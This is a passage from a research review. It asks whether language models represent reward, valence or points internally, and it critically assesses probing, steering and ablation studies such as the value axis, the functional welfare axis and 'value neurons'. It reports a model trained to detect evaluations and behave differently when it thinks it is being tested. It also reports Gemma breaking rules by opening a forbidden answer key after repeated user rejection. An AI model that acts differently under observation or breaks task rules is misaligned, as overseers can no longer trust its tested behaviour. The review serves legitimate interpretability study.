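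These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers fitted and scored the probes on the same prompts, as they acknowledge. The templates allow only 36 distinct prompts, so few that a probe can reach an AUC of 1.00 even on random labels. The R² of 0.87 is also the best result from a search over 320 sites (16 layers, five token positions and four places within each layer).

For comparison, Bianco and Shiller trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word or pair of words occurs. Its AUC was 0.259, worse than guessing. Reversing its predictions raised this to 0.741, compared with 1.00 for the probes. The baseline probably had a fault, because every pain prompt contains the word "pain" and every pleasure prompt contains the word "pleasure", so a word counter should have separated them perfectly. The probes' advantage over it is therefore not evidence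 that the network represents valence (how good or bad something is) beyond the wording.

### Pushing the choice from 3 towards 2

Bianco and Shiller then tested whether the pain–pleasure difference affects the choice. They steered at the last token of the prompt, along the difference in means from pain prompts to pleasure prompts, scaled to length 1. They tracked the margin m, the model's raw score (logit) for answering "2" minus its raw score for "3". If we ignore all other answers, the margin converts to a probability as follows:

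P(2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

Without steering, the margin was 1.25, and e^(−1.25) is about 0.287, so P(2) = 1/1.287, or about 78%. The table shows the main results converted the same way.

| Intervention at the last token | Margin | Chance of 2 rather than 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 78% |
| Push of 200 towards pleasure, layer 15 | 2.19 | 90% |
| Push of 200 towards pain, layer 15 | −0.31 | 42% |
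| Largest rise from a push on the attention output, layer 14 | 3.25 | 96% |
| Largest fall from a push on the attention output, layer 14 | −0.94 | 28% |
| Remove the direction, layer 15 | 1.13 | 75% |
| Replace the whole activation with a class average, layer 15 | 1.25 | 78% |

The attention output is what a layer adds to the current token after collecting information from earlier ones. Pushes to this output had the largest effect, and a change from 28% to 96% would be a real change in behaviour.

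These effects appeared only with very large pushes. Strengths of 1 or 2 did essentially nothing at layer 15. To check their method, the researchers also pushed along the direction that separates "2" from "3" in the network's final output step. At a strength of 200, that moved the margin by 50 or more, while the same push along the pleasure direction moved it by about 1. They warn that such strong pushes may take the network's activations outside their normal range. At layer 13 the effect reversed, and a push towards pleasure made the model more likely to pick 3.

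The tests of necessity showed very little effect. Replacing the whole activation at layer 15 with the average for pain prompts, or for pleasure prompts, left the margin unchanged at exactly 1.25. Bianco and Shiller suggest that the information is spread over many parts of the network, or that an average over prompts was a poor substitute for an activation from a matched prompt. The choice may instead take shape later. Although they describe layers 14 and 15 as late, 26 more layers follow, and each can still draw information about the pain clause from earlier tokens.

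These results also seem to come from only a few prompts. In both the replacement and the removal test, the lowest margin across prompts equalled the highest, which would be odd for a varied set. The steering correlations have n = 38 and used 19 strengths. If n counts every pairing of a prompt with a strength, there were only two prompts.

Many of the results for single attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention step) are changes of 0.063, which shifts the chance of picking 2 by about one percentage point. Almost all the reported margins are multiples of 1/16, or 0.0625, which suggests the model ran in a low-precision number format, so 0.063 could be a single rounding step. Bianco and Shiller conclude that the effect is distributed across heads, with head 2 contributing most clearly, but a difference of one rounding step is too small to rank the heads by.

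The internal measurements also don't match the behaviour. A margin of 1.25 implies the model would pick 3 about 22% of the time, yet it picked 3 in none of the 500 trials with numerical pain. Picking 2 in 99% of trials requires a margin of about 4.6. In the head-level tests, the margins were close to 1.25 for pain and pleasure prompts separately, so averaging over very different prompts doesn't seem to explain the mismatch. Perhaps the behavioural runs and the internal measurements used different prompt formats.

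The design also confounds valence with the option number, which more prompts wouldn't fix. Pain prompts contain "if you select 3" and pleasure prompts contain "if you select 2", so the pleasure-minus-pain direction also captures the change from "3" to "2" in the clause. Pushing along it could favour the answer "2" for that reason alone. It is also unclear what a true valence direction should do here, because making option 3 seem more pleasant in a pain prompt should raise the rate of picking 3. Researchers could separate the effect of valence from that of the number by attaching pain and pleasure to each option equally often.

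The most important limit on what the experiment shows about points is that options 1, 2 and 3 earned 1, 2 and 3 points in every prompt. Because each option's points never changed, neither the probes nor the steering could isolate a signal for points. Bianco and Shiller were looking for valence in a game that happened to use points, and their results don't distinguish the task-quantity hypothesis from any of the others.

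### Making one option seem better

Later steering experiments avoid some of these problems, but they also study valence without points. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built a steering direction by contrasting short first-person passages about good states, such as contentment and relief, with passages about bad ones, such as distress and dread. With steering off, a model wrote about its visits to two meaningless places, for example "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers ran the same text through the model again and added the direction only at the turns about one zone. They then turned steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

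The text was identical in every condition, so any effect had to come from the activations the model had stored for the earlier turns. Five of the seven open models tested favoured a zone after a positive push and avoided it after a negative one, in proportion to the strength of the push. Pushes of equal size in random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. The experiment is similar to the steering test proposed above for the number game, with zones in place of numbers.

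In one variation, the passages described another person's visit, and the effect was about the same size. The push also changed the model's predictions of what a third person, who had been to neither zone, would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model treats the induced state as a property of the zone. A points direction could work the same way, by marking option 3 as the one worth most to any player. The model could then choose well without estimating its own reward.

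Berg and Kaiser also ran the experiment on successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 32B. The hidden push had almost no effect on the base model's choices and only a small one after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Most of the effect appeared during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two given answers. The base model may have shown little effect because it is bad at answering direct questions, but that explanation is less convincing for the fine-tuned model. Training on preferences therefore seems to have connected an existing valence signal to choice, at least in this one model family. Direct preference optimisation uses ready-made comparisons instead of scoring the model's new attempts, so the result isn't direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

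The results of such experiments depend heavily on the control. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Qwen 2.5 72B could press a button that promised relief or give the user a better answer. It chose relief in 2.7% of trials without steering and in 40.9% with a pain direction added. A random direction raised the figure to 28.4%, so about two-thirds of the increase was not specific to pain. The alternative offered also matters. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) compared pain with sadness in models that could press a harmful button. Sadness sometimes led to as many harmful choices as pain when the other option was a switch connected to nothing, but pain led to at least 13 percentage points more when the other option was a harmless action, such as turning on a desk lamp.

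Even with good controls, a direction that changes a model's choices may not be a feeling. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a review of this literature, argues that the experiments don't yet distinguish valence from preferences, judgements about value, or beliefs about a character's state. An actor, for example, can keep track of an injured character's pain without feeling any. Points raise the same difficulty in a simpler form, because a model can represent 3 points as the best result in a game without representing anything about its own prospects.

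### Learning from points

In the number game the model reads the rules once and answers. In other tasks it has to learn from experience which actions earn points, and for this reinforcement learning has a standard quantity, the temporal-difference error. Let Q(s, a) be the total future points that an agent expects if it takes action a in state s. After acting, the agent receives r points and reaches a new state s′. The error is

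δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later points. The agent then adds a fraction of δ to its old estimate.

Suppose an agent at the start of a game expects 4 points from going left. It goes left, earns nothing and sees an apple, and now expects 9 points from its best move. With γ = 0.99, the temporal-difference error is 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 4 = 4.91. The error is positive even though the agent has earned no points, because going left turned out better than it expected. If it adds a tenth of the error to its estimate for going left, the estimate rises from 4 to 4.49. The agent then makes its best move, which earns 6 points and ends the game, so the error is 6 − 9 = −3. If it had expected no points, the error would have been +6. The same number of points can therefore make the error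 positive, negative or zero, depending on what the agent expected.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for this quantity inside Llama 3 70B. Their first task was a text version of the game above. The prompt contained an instruction to get as many points as possible, followed by a record of each episode, such as picking left, seeing an apple, picking right and getting 9 points. The first seven of the 30 episodes used random moves, and Llama chose the moves in the rest. It did clearly better than chance and often found the best route, while the 8B version stayed near chance. An agent that learned from temporal-difference errors predicted Llama's choices better than one that counted only immediate points.

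The team trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of Llama's 80 layers, using activations from just before each choice. The best-matching feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the agent's temporal-difference error, so the two share about a third of their variation. To make surprises more common, the researchers had included games in which the rewards or routes changed halfway through. In the example runs that the paper plots, the feature also jumped when the model reached an unexpected state, before it had received any points there, which is hard to explain if the feature tracks only the last number of points in the text.

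Setting this one feature to zero made Llama play significantly worse and made its choices less like those of the learning agent. Forcing it to a strongly negative value weakened the match between later features and both Q and the error. As a control, the team removed the feature in the same layer that correlated least with the error, and Llama's choices did not become less like the agent's. This control is fairly weak, because a feature with almost no correlation may rarely be active during the game, in which case removing it would do little. A stricter control would remove features that are as active as the first one but track something else, such as the last number in the text.

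In a second task, Llama read the moves of other agents as they learned to cross a five-by-five grid, and had to predict each next move. Reaching the goal earned +1 and any other step −1. Llama predicted the moves better with the true points than with random ones, and removing four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the temporal-difference error made its predictions much worse. Yet swapping every plus and minus sign hurt its predictions less than leaving the points out. Llama may have used the number partly as a marker for the goal, which would work with either sign. If it had treated +1 as good and −1 as bad, the swapped signs should have misled it. The points also belonged to another agent, so Llama could succeed at this task without representing anything about its own score.

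The third task is the most revealing because it involved no points. Llama read a sequence of words produced by a random walk through a network of 15 nodes and had to predict the next word. An agent can learn the layout of such a network using a temporal-difference error, by comparing the places it expects to visit with the places it does visit. The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.60 with that error, compared with 0.18 for a simpler measure of how surprising each word was. Removing the best-matching feature in layer 64 lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% (the highest expected accuracy was 25%). So a feature that resembles a temporal-difference error need not be related to reward. It may be part of a general method for correcting predictions, which Llama also applies to points when the text contains them.

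Demircan and colleagues point out that these features came from learning to predict text, with no reinforcement learning objective. A model can therefore learn to handle points in a prompt before it is trained on any reward. That fits the task-quantity hypothesis, though reinforcement learning could later reuse what the model has learned. Xu and colleagues have since searched for temporal-difference signals in reasoning models, where the reward is for the model's own answer, and other researchers have built the value axis from feedback of +1 and −1 within a conversation. The Llama features can't show whether points and training reward share a representation, because each autoencoder was trained on activations from only one task. It isn't known whether the layer 34 feature responds to anything outside its game of apples and oranges, such as a program that is about to fail its tests.

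## Do success in a conversation and reward in training use the same direction?

The signals that Demircan and colleagues found each came from a single task. To connect points in a prompt with training reward, a signal has to appear in both settings, and two papers look for one that does. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) starts with feedback written into a conversation, finds a direction, and then examines how further training affects it. *How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) finds a direction using a training run whose reward never appeared in the model's input, then tests it on unrelated tasks.

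### A direction built from +1 and −1

Jiang and colleagues used a guessing game in which a user asks the model to rewrite paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash or naming a gemstone. The user replies +1 if the rewrite meets the criterion and −1 if it doesn't, and allows up to five attempts at each paragraph. The criterion stays the same for the whole game, so once the model has worked it out, it can get +1 on its first attempt at each later paragraph.

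Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 games in the style of Qwen3-8B, the small open model being studied, which let the researchers choose the paragraph (from the second to the sixth) where the player discovers the criterion. Of the 50 criteria, a program checked the mechanical ones and Opus judged the others, so that every +1 and −1 matched the text. Qwen did not play the games, but read the finished versions with the player's turns presented as its own.

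The axis comes from the first paragraph after the discovery. In the paper's example the criterion is a dash, and the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." Up to the dash, the rewrite would still earn −1. After the dash it is sure of +1, although the user has not yet replied. The researchers take the average activation over the words after the dash, subtract the average over the words before it, and then average the result over all N games:

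v = (1/N) Σ (mean h after the criterion is met − mean h before it).

They measure new text along the axis by averaging the cosine similarity between v and each token's activation. They define value as the likelihood that the model's current strategy will achieve its goal. If achieving the goal earns a reward of +1, this likelihood equals the expected reward V defined earlier, which Xu and colleagues looked for in individual neurons.

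On 25 criteria not used to build it, the axis separated words before the turning point from words after it with an AUROC (the same measure as AUC) above 0.95 at layers 21 (used for the main results) and 22. The axis therefore doesn't only detect dashes or gemstones, but a direction for "late in the paragraph" could also score well on this test, because the words after the turning point always come later, for new criteria as well as old. The results on mathematics and code are therefore more informative.

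Jiang and colleagues also multiplied the axis by the matrix that turns final activations into a score for each token, to see which tokens the axis promotes. They point to Chinese words of encouragement among the top 30, including ones for "figure out a way", "go further" and "bonus points". "Bonus points" looks directly related to earning points, but it ranks 16th, behind "other issues" (first), "omission" (second) and "mining, etc." (fourth).

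The game uses +1 and −1 only as labels for success and failure. The rules include no instruction to collect points, and no paragraph is worth more than another. So the axis may represent success at a task the user has set, and the way it was constructed doesn't show whether 3 points would produce a larger shift along it than 1.

### Does the axis follow expected success?

The researchers had Qwen attempt 455 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and then asked whether it thought its answer was correct. Readings on the axis were higher for the reply "yes" than for "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the pattern reversed, so the axis does not just respond to agreement. Readings over the last ten tokens before the reply also separated answers Qwen usually called correct from those it usually called incorrect, with an AUROC above 0.75.

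Of 4,550 attempts at these questions, 1,584 contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "I made a mistake", which the researchers counted as backtracking. Values along the axis were lower on average in those attempts, and dropped sharply just before the model backtracked.

Pushing activations along the axis towards high value made Qwen more likely to say that a half-finished attempt would succeed and less likely to backtrack, and pushing them the other way had the opposite effects. On 225 programming problems, pushing towards high value gave shorter solutions with fewer comments, while pushing towards low value gave long solutions with rambling comments. So the axis affects behaviour in the way one would expect from a signal of confidence.

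The test on code gives less support to the idea that the axis measures expected reward. The researchers damaged correct solutions in four ways, and the axis reading was higher for the original in all four. The gap, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), was 1.05 for solutions with their lines shuffled and 0.69 for solutions with every variable renamed to a single letter. It was smaller for logical bugs and syntax errors. But a program with renamed variables should still pass its tests, while one with a syntax error will not run. An accurate estimate of the chance of passing would therefore barely change after renaming and fall sharply after a syntax error. The axis seems to respond at least partly to how orderly the code looks.

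### What preference training did to the axis

Jiang and colleagues next trained 50 copies of Qwen, each to prefer a different word, such as "grapefruit" or "accordion". They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y₁)/π₀(y₁) − log π(y₂)/π₀(y₂) ] ).

Here y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the rejected one, π₀ is the model before training, and σ is the function that converts a margin into a probability. The strength β was 0.1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than π₀ to give y₁ and less likely to give y₂. The formula does not include the value axis.

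After training, the copies picked their preferred word from a short list in 88% of trials, up from 27%. To see whether the axis had changed too, the researchers placed each word on the list in the assistant's reply and measured the value along the axis there. The preferred word ranked highest in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%, which was about the rate expected by chance with four or five options. The share rose in 44 of the 50 models. Ten more models learned to avoid a word, and the share of trials in which that word ranked lowest rose from 21.9% to 27.3%.

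The change carried over to ordinary sentences. When the researchers put the preferred word into a sentence about, for example, entertainers on cruise ships, its reading rose about 25 times as much as the readings for words the model had not learned to prefer. The change also affected unrelated work. When the models were asked to use their preferred word in variable names, they wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did when pushed towards high value. Avoided words had the opposite effect, and control words had almost none.

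This is the best evidence so far that training can link a direction found from prompts to something the training favours. The readings before and after training come from the same words, so this result avoids the earlier problem of a feature seeming to change only because the model now writes different text. But DPO is related to reinforcement learning, not identical to it, and the effect is modest. The models chose their preferred word far more often than the axis ranked it first, so they cannot simply have been picking the word with the highest reading.

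The axis may partly track how closely a text resembles what the model would have written itself. This would explain part of the result, because DPO makes the preferred word much more probable in the assistant's turn. It would also explain the low readings on shuffled or oddly named code, but it explains the effects of steering less easily. Comparing preferred words with other words that the model found equally probable would help settle this.

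Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward or preference, also raised the readings. After Qwen trained on worked solutions from GSM8K, readings on the axis rose for solutions to new GSM8K problems, but not for a harder benchmark it had not trained on. So a rise on this axis after training doesn't mean that reward caused it.

### Confidence or desire?

If the axis represented how strongly the model prefers an option, pushing an option along it should make the model choose that option more often. Jiang and colleagues tested this in the original Qwen model by adding the axis only at the words in the user's message that named one option. Qwen chose that option about 38% of the time without a push, and less often with a push in either direction. DPO also barely changed the readings in the user's message. Across ten of the trained models, the preferred word ranked highest there in 19.3% of trials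 before DPO and 20.2% after, while in the assistant's reply the share rose from 24.1% to 35.9%.

The researchers conclude that the value axis reflects the assistant's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable an option is. This conclusion counts against treating the axis as a reward variable. It also doesn't fit the going-well hypothesis as stated above, because a direction that represents good news should also make an option more attractive.

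An appendix to the paper describes a better candidate for a shared direction, the boundary axis, which was built from the same games. It contrasts the whole paragraph written just after the player's first +1 with the paragraph that earned it. DPO raised the preferred word's ranking on this axis in both the user's message and the assistant's reply. Pushing an option along the axis raised how often Qwen chose that option from 37.7% to 44.1%. The push along the value axis failed, which suggests that not just any disturbance makes an option more popular.

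Jiang and colleagues suggest that the boundary axis encodes how good something is, meaning how likely it is to win the user's approval. A reward variable would play a similar role in the number game. But Berg and Kaiser found with their zones that a valence direction with no connection to scores can also change choices. The effect of the boundary axis, 6.4 percentage points averaged over ten words, could come from the same kind of general valence.

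### A model that expects to be tested

One case study concerns a version of Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B that other researchers had trained to recognise evaluations. They fine-tuned it on invented documents that describe "Wood Labs" as a company that evaluates AI models. They also trained it to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code when it believed it was being evaluated, and to leave them out otherwise.

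Jiang and colleagues built a new value axis for Nemotron and read it just before the model answered a programming question. The evaluation prompts mentioned Wood Labs in the system prompt, and the deployment prompts mentioned a public deployment. Both gave almost the same readings in the model without the extra training. In the trained model, the evaluation prompts gave higher readings, with a Cohen's d of about 0.7 at layer 26. If both sets of readings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen evaluation prompt would give a higher reading than a randomly chosen deployment prompt about 69% of the time.

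The researchers offer two explanations. The model may link evaluation with expected reward, or evaluations may be easier for it to succeed at because they come with a clear requirement, the type hint. The second explanation doesn't require the model to have a concept of reward, and other results in the paper make it plausible. On about 57,000 real user prompts, readings on the axis in Qwen were highest for narrowly specified jobs, such as extracting a figure from a passage, and lower for open-ended or politically sensitive ones. A third of the prompts in the top quarter were extraction tasks, compared with none in the bottom quarter. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model to follow an equally clear rule in deployment and no rule under evaluation, then checking which prompts have higher readings.

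The pattern in the user prompts was almost absent in Qwen's base model, even though the researchers gave it the same tokens as the post-trained model. So post-training changed what the direction responds to. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether pretraining or post-training created the direction.

### A direction built from training reward

Han and colleagues wanted training reward to have as few associations as possible, so their model moves through a maze of emoji tiles that carry no obvious good or bad feeling: a ruler, a card index and a receipt. At each step, a message gives the model's position and the four neighbouring tiles, and the model replies with N, E, S or W. The researchers call the rewarded emoji Gold, the punished one Mold and the ordinary one Path, but the model never sees these names. Africa reports in *functional-wellbeing*, a replication of the study, that Gold is worth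 +20, Mold −10 and each step on Path −0.1. Only the training algorithm uses these numbers. It is the variant of GRPO in which the size of a reward affects the weights.

After training their main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the researchers recorded its activations at the end of many paths through the maze, as it chose its last move. Call the average activation G for paths that ended on Gold, M for those that ended on Mold and P for those that ended on Path. The reward and punishment vectors are then

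v_Gold = G − (M + P)/2 and v_Mold = M − (G + P)/2.

The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.85, according to Africa. Han and colleagues interpret the vectors as two ends of a single axis, which they call the functional welfare axis. By welfare, they mean how well things are going for the model relative to its goals, and they do not claim that the model experiences anything.

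The way the vectors are built pushes their cosine below zero. Without P, v_Gold would be G − M and v_Mold would be M − G, so the cosine would be exactly −1 whatever the model had learned. With P, if G, M and P have equal length (taken as 1) and are at right angles to one another, the dot product of the two vectors is −0.75 and the squared length of each is 1.5, which gives a cosine of −0.5. In reply to a reader's question along these lines, Han said that the vectors remain opposed when the researchers subtract only P from each. That is a much stronger result, because subtracting the same P from two unrelated averages would give a cosine of +0.5. Han added that P lies somewhere between G and M, although the three form a triangle and not a straight line.

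Africa's results have the same problem, but comparing stages of training gets around it. The cosine was −0.54 in Qwen3-4B, close to what unrelated averages could produce. In the larger Qwen3-14B, it was +0.15 at step 100 of training and −0.86 at step 375. The formula was the same at both points, so the change must come from training. In a run where Llama 3.1 8B failed to master the maze, the cosine stayed at +0.09. Learning which tile is good seems to separate the two vectors, and exposure to rewards alone is not enough.

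Han and colleagues also compared their axis with vectors for 171 emotions, each made from stories about characters who feel that emotion. The method came from Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who had used it on Claude. The main component of variation among the emotion vectors runs roughly from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones. Williams reports that Gold fell on the pleasant side and Mold on the unpleasant side, and that vectors made the same way before the maze training showed no such split. The cosine between the axis and the emotion component was only 0.12, so they share about 1.4% of their squared length. The split is more interesting than the cosine because it appeared only after training, but the two directions are still different.

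### What the maze axis does outside the maze

Adding the punishment vector on unrelated tasks made the model describe its own state more negatively. The model also put less probability on "True" when asked whether an answer it had just given was correct. It refused more requests, and in mathematics problems it got stuck in long loops of announcing and retracting mistakes. Adding the reward vector had the opposite effects.

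The vectors had the same effects in copies of the model that had not been trained on the maze, and Han and colleagues also found these effects in models with no post-training. They conclude that training used a direction that already existed. In a copy without maze training, the axis did not distinguish Gold from Mold, as expected, since its training had not tied rulers to reward, but the axis still responded to right and wrong answers.

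To check whether the model simply preferred rulers to card indexes, the researchers swapped the emoji, so that the one they had rewarded now brought a punishment and the other way round. The effects followed the reward rather than the emoji. They also held across model families, according to *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, the ICML version. Han and colleagues report that the effects also held across model sizes and reinforcement learning algorithms, and under both full fine-tuning and training of a small set of added weights.

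The most important control for the question of reward is supervised fine-tuning. The effects largely persisted when models learned the maze this way, without reinforcement learning. A model can therefore learn to place Gold at the good end of the axis without any reward, whatever the axis represents.

The axis also distinguished right from wrong answers to GSM8K problems and to MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This is the closest result to the transfer test described earlier in this report, in which a direction found from training reward is applied unchanged to success in a conversation. But as Williams explains, on GSM8K the researchers took the reading immediately after telling the model "That's right" or "That's wrong". A direction that responds to approving words would distinguish right from wrong answers there as well as one that estimates success. The readings show that a reward-derived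 direction responds to feedback in the text, but not that it anticipates a score.

It is also unclear whether the axis tracks the amount of reward. When a reader asked whether paths with a higher total reward also score higher on it, Han did not know, but expected that they would and planned to check. If a path that collects +20 after three steps scored the same as one that collects it after 30, the axis would be tracking the outcome rather than the reward value used in training.

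Han wrote some of the test questions to explore whether the trained model sees itself as wanting Gold. The model had learned to reach Gold, and its activations placed Gold at the good end of a general axis, but there was no sign that it likes the rewarded emoji outside the maze. Han described this as probably a null result, though the team had not studied it rigorously. It agrees with Turner's expectation that training strengthens a way of acting in a situation and need not create a desire for whatever came with the reward.

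Williams also notes that the reading comes as the model commits to a move, and that Han and colleagues report no separate values for the moves it could have made instead. There is also no evidence that the model uses the reading to learn, since the training algorithm changes the weights directly. Williams finds better evidence for values that guide choice in work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in Gemma-3-27B that predicts which of two tasks the model will pick. Steering along this direction could make the model pick a task it would not otherwise have chosen. But removing the direction barely changed the model's ordinary choices, and steering did not work in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

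### Comparing the two axes

| | Value axis | Functional welfare axis |
|---|---|---|
| Made from | Words written after and before a paragraph meets the user's criterion | Moves onto rewarded and punished tiles |
| Score the model could read | +1 or −1 from the user | None |
| Main model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
| Push towards success | More confidence, less backtracking, shorter code | More confidence, less backtracking, fewer refusals, more positive answers |
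| Present before the training in question | Yes, before DPO; the role of earlier post-training is unknown | Yes, including in models with only pretraining |
| Choice between options | No increase when pushed in the user's message | No test reported |

The two axes have such similar effects on confidence and backtracking that they could well be the same. Jiang and colleagues describe the functional welfare axis as related to theirs, but they did not measure the overlap, and there appears to be no published study that does. The published vectors cannot be compared directly because they come from two models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions, which leaves the cosine between them undefined. To measure the overlap, someone would have to build both axes in one model. Similar effects on behaviour are only weak evidence that the axes are the same, because many different disturbances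 might make a model doubt its work.

The results count against the hypothesis that the axes represent a mere task quantity, because both respond to code and mathematical arguments, which contain no amounts to compare. The results also fit poorly with a representation of being graded, which should be equally strong for right and wrong answers. Of the four hypotheses, the going-well hypothesis best fits the functional welfare axis. That axis exists before reinforcement learning, has some connection with pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and is also recruited by training without reward. The value axis looks narrower, more like confidence in the work at hand.

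The reward-variable hypothesis could still be true if the variable formed during pretraining and later training increased its influence. Berg and Kaiser found a partly similar pattern in checkpoints of OLMo 2 32B. Their valence direction had a cosine close to 1 between checkpoints, from the base model onwards, but its influence on choice grew mainly during DPO. That influence was slightly smaller after the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is the stage closest to the reward in question.

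Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) come closest to connecting the two lines of work in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*. They replicated the functional welfare axis for Gemma 3 27B and measured the model's position on it in conversations where a user kept rejecting its answers, for example with "Still wrong. Think harder." Each conversation had a matched control with the same task and number of turns but nothing to frustrate the model. Rejection moved the readings towards the punished end, most when the user rejected answers to ordinary requests. In those conversations, a judge's rating of the frustration in Gemma's last reply rose from 0.33 to 4.58 out of 10.

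Words in a prompt can move a model along a direction that comes from training reward. The researchers treat their version of the axis as reliable for the direction of a change but not its size. Their other measures agreed only in part. The desperation measure, for example, was highest when a user was in crisis and nobody had rejected anything. Rejection also affected behaviour. Gemma broke rules in 65% of trials after seven rejections and in 49% after seven neutral replies, mostly because it opened a forbidden answer key more often. Steering activations towards desperation did not reproduce this effect, although the steering was weak. The team did not report testing whether steering along the functional welfare axis would reproduce it.

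Rejection is still very different from an offer of points. It signals failure, often after several attempts, and resembles social disapproval as much as a low score. The going-well hypothesis predicts the movement without invoking a concept of reward. A promise of 3 points for an action not yet taken has none of these features. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Han and colleagues varied such a promise and measured the model's position on their axis while the model considered it.

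## Can expected reward or a reward model's score be read from the policy?

Another way to look for reward inside a policy is to score its answers and fit a probe that predicts the scores from its activations. This is easy when the prompt contains the score. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026), linear probes at the score tokens recovered the scores with an R² above 0.85 in late layers. Expected reward is harder to recover because no token contains it and the network would have to work it out from the problem.

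### A probe for the chance of success

Xu and colleagues looked for expected reward mainly in versions of Qwen 2.5 that had gone through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They trained a small network, the value probe, to take the activation at one layer and output an estimate V of the chance that the final answer will be right. The probe learns from the temporal-difference error, here the change in its own estimate from one token to the next:

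δ = γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1}).

After the last token, the error is r − V(s_T), where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors. If the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.5 at some token, the squared error there is about 0.01, and training pulls the two estimates together. The outcome appears only in the final error, and its influence spreads back to earlier tokens over many rounds of training.

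Xu and colleagues then tested how few coordinates of the activation the probe needs. They ranked the coordinates by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe, and discarded the lowest-ranked. They then measured how well the probe's estimate, made before the first token of the answer, separated problems the model went on to solve from problems it got wrong. This separation, measured by AUC, barely changed when less than 1% of the coordinates remained. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons, after brain cells that respond to the value of an option. A few coordinates are therefore enough for this probe, but the discarded ones may carry the same information.

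The estimates are only moderately accurate. Across four models and two benchmarks, the AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.73 and averaged 0.67. Predictions from the length of the question, which require no access to the network, had an average AUC of 0.62 and beat the value neurons on both benchmarks for Qwen3.5-0.8B. The comparison also favored the value neurons, because the researchers reported their AUC at the best pruning level. At the end of the answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8, but by then the activation can reflect the whole solution.

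### What breaks without the value neurons?

To test whether the model uses these coordinates, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% (about 36 of the 3,584 in their 7B model) to zero in one layer at a time. The intact model solved 75.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage it solved after they zeroed 1% of the coordinates, chosen in different ways.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random | From a next-token probe | Chosen by Wanda |
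|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 73.4 |

The next-token probe had the same design but was trained to predict the next token instead of success. Wanda is a method for shrinking networks based on the size of both their weights and their activations.

Setting the layer 2 value neurons to zero cut accuracy on GSM8K from 93.0% to 52.8% but barely changed factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of factual questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

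Xu and colleagues treat this contrast as tentative evidence that the value neurons are specific to reward. But the tasks may also differ in how much text the model has to write. Suppose the damage gives each token a 1 in 700 chance of derailing the model, whatever it is writing. A 500-token solution would then have a (1 − 1/700)^500, or about 49%, chance of being completed without derailing. That would cut an accuracy of 75.2% to about 37%, which is about the accuracy found at layer 2. A ten-token answer to a factual question would have an almost 99% chance. A fairer comparison would have the damaged model write long texts that involve no reasoning.

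The researchers also raise the concern that value neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations. Transformers often have a few coordinates hundreds of times larger than the rest, and most current models divide the whole activation by its overall size before passing it to a layer. Suppose one coordinate is 300 and the other 3,583 are about 1. Setting the large one to zero shrinks the overall size by a factor of about five, so every other coordinate becomes about five times too big after rescaling. The model could then fail even if the large coordinate carried no information about success.

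Xu and colleagues address part of this concern in an appendix, where they test four other ways of choosing what to zero at layer 2, all taken from research on outliers in transformers. Zeroing the "massive activations" left accuracy on MATH500 at 76.0%. The most harmful control, "rogue dimensions", lowered it to 65.8%, while zeroing the value neurons lowered it to 37.0%. The best-known outliers therefore don't explain the result at layer 2. But the team ran these controls only at that layer, and the collapse to 1.2% came at layer 5. The appendix also doesn't give the number of coordinates zeroed in each control. A stronger test would replace each value neuron's activation with its average over many problems, which would keep its typical size and remove only what varies between problems.

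Large activations could also explain why value neurons seem to exist before reinforcement learning, since the coordinates with large activations would tend to stay the same through such training. Xu and colleagues compared the value neurons of the base model with those of two models that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. Each trained model shared about 16 of its 36 value neurons with the base model. The number of coordinates in both sets, divided by the number in either, was 0.28 for one model and 0.29 for the other, against 0.005 by chance. If the overlap does reflect a value signal, pretraining probably created that signal, and the experiment doesn't test whether reinforcement learning gave it more influence.

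The researchers also warn that a probe trained on different sampled answers might select different neurons. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but don't report its results. The paper concludes that the interventions confirm a specific tie to reward, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

### Neurons for surprise

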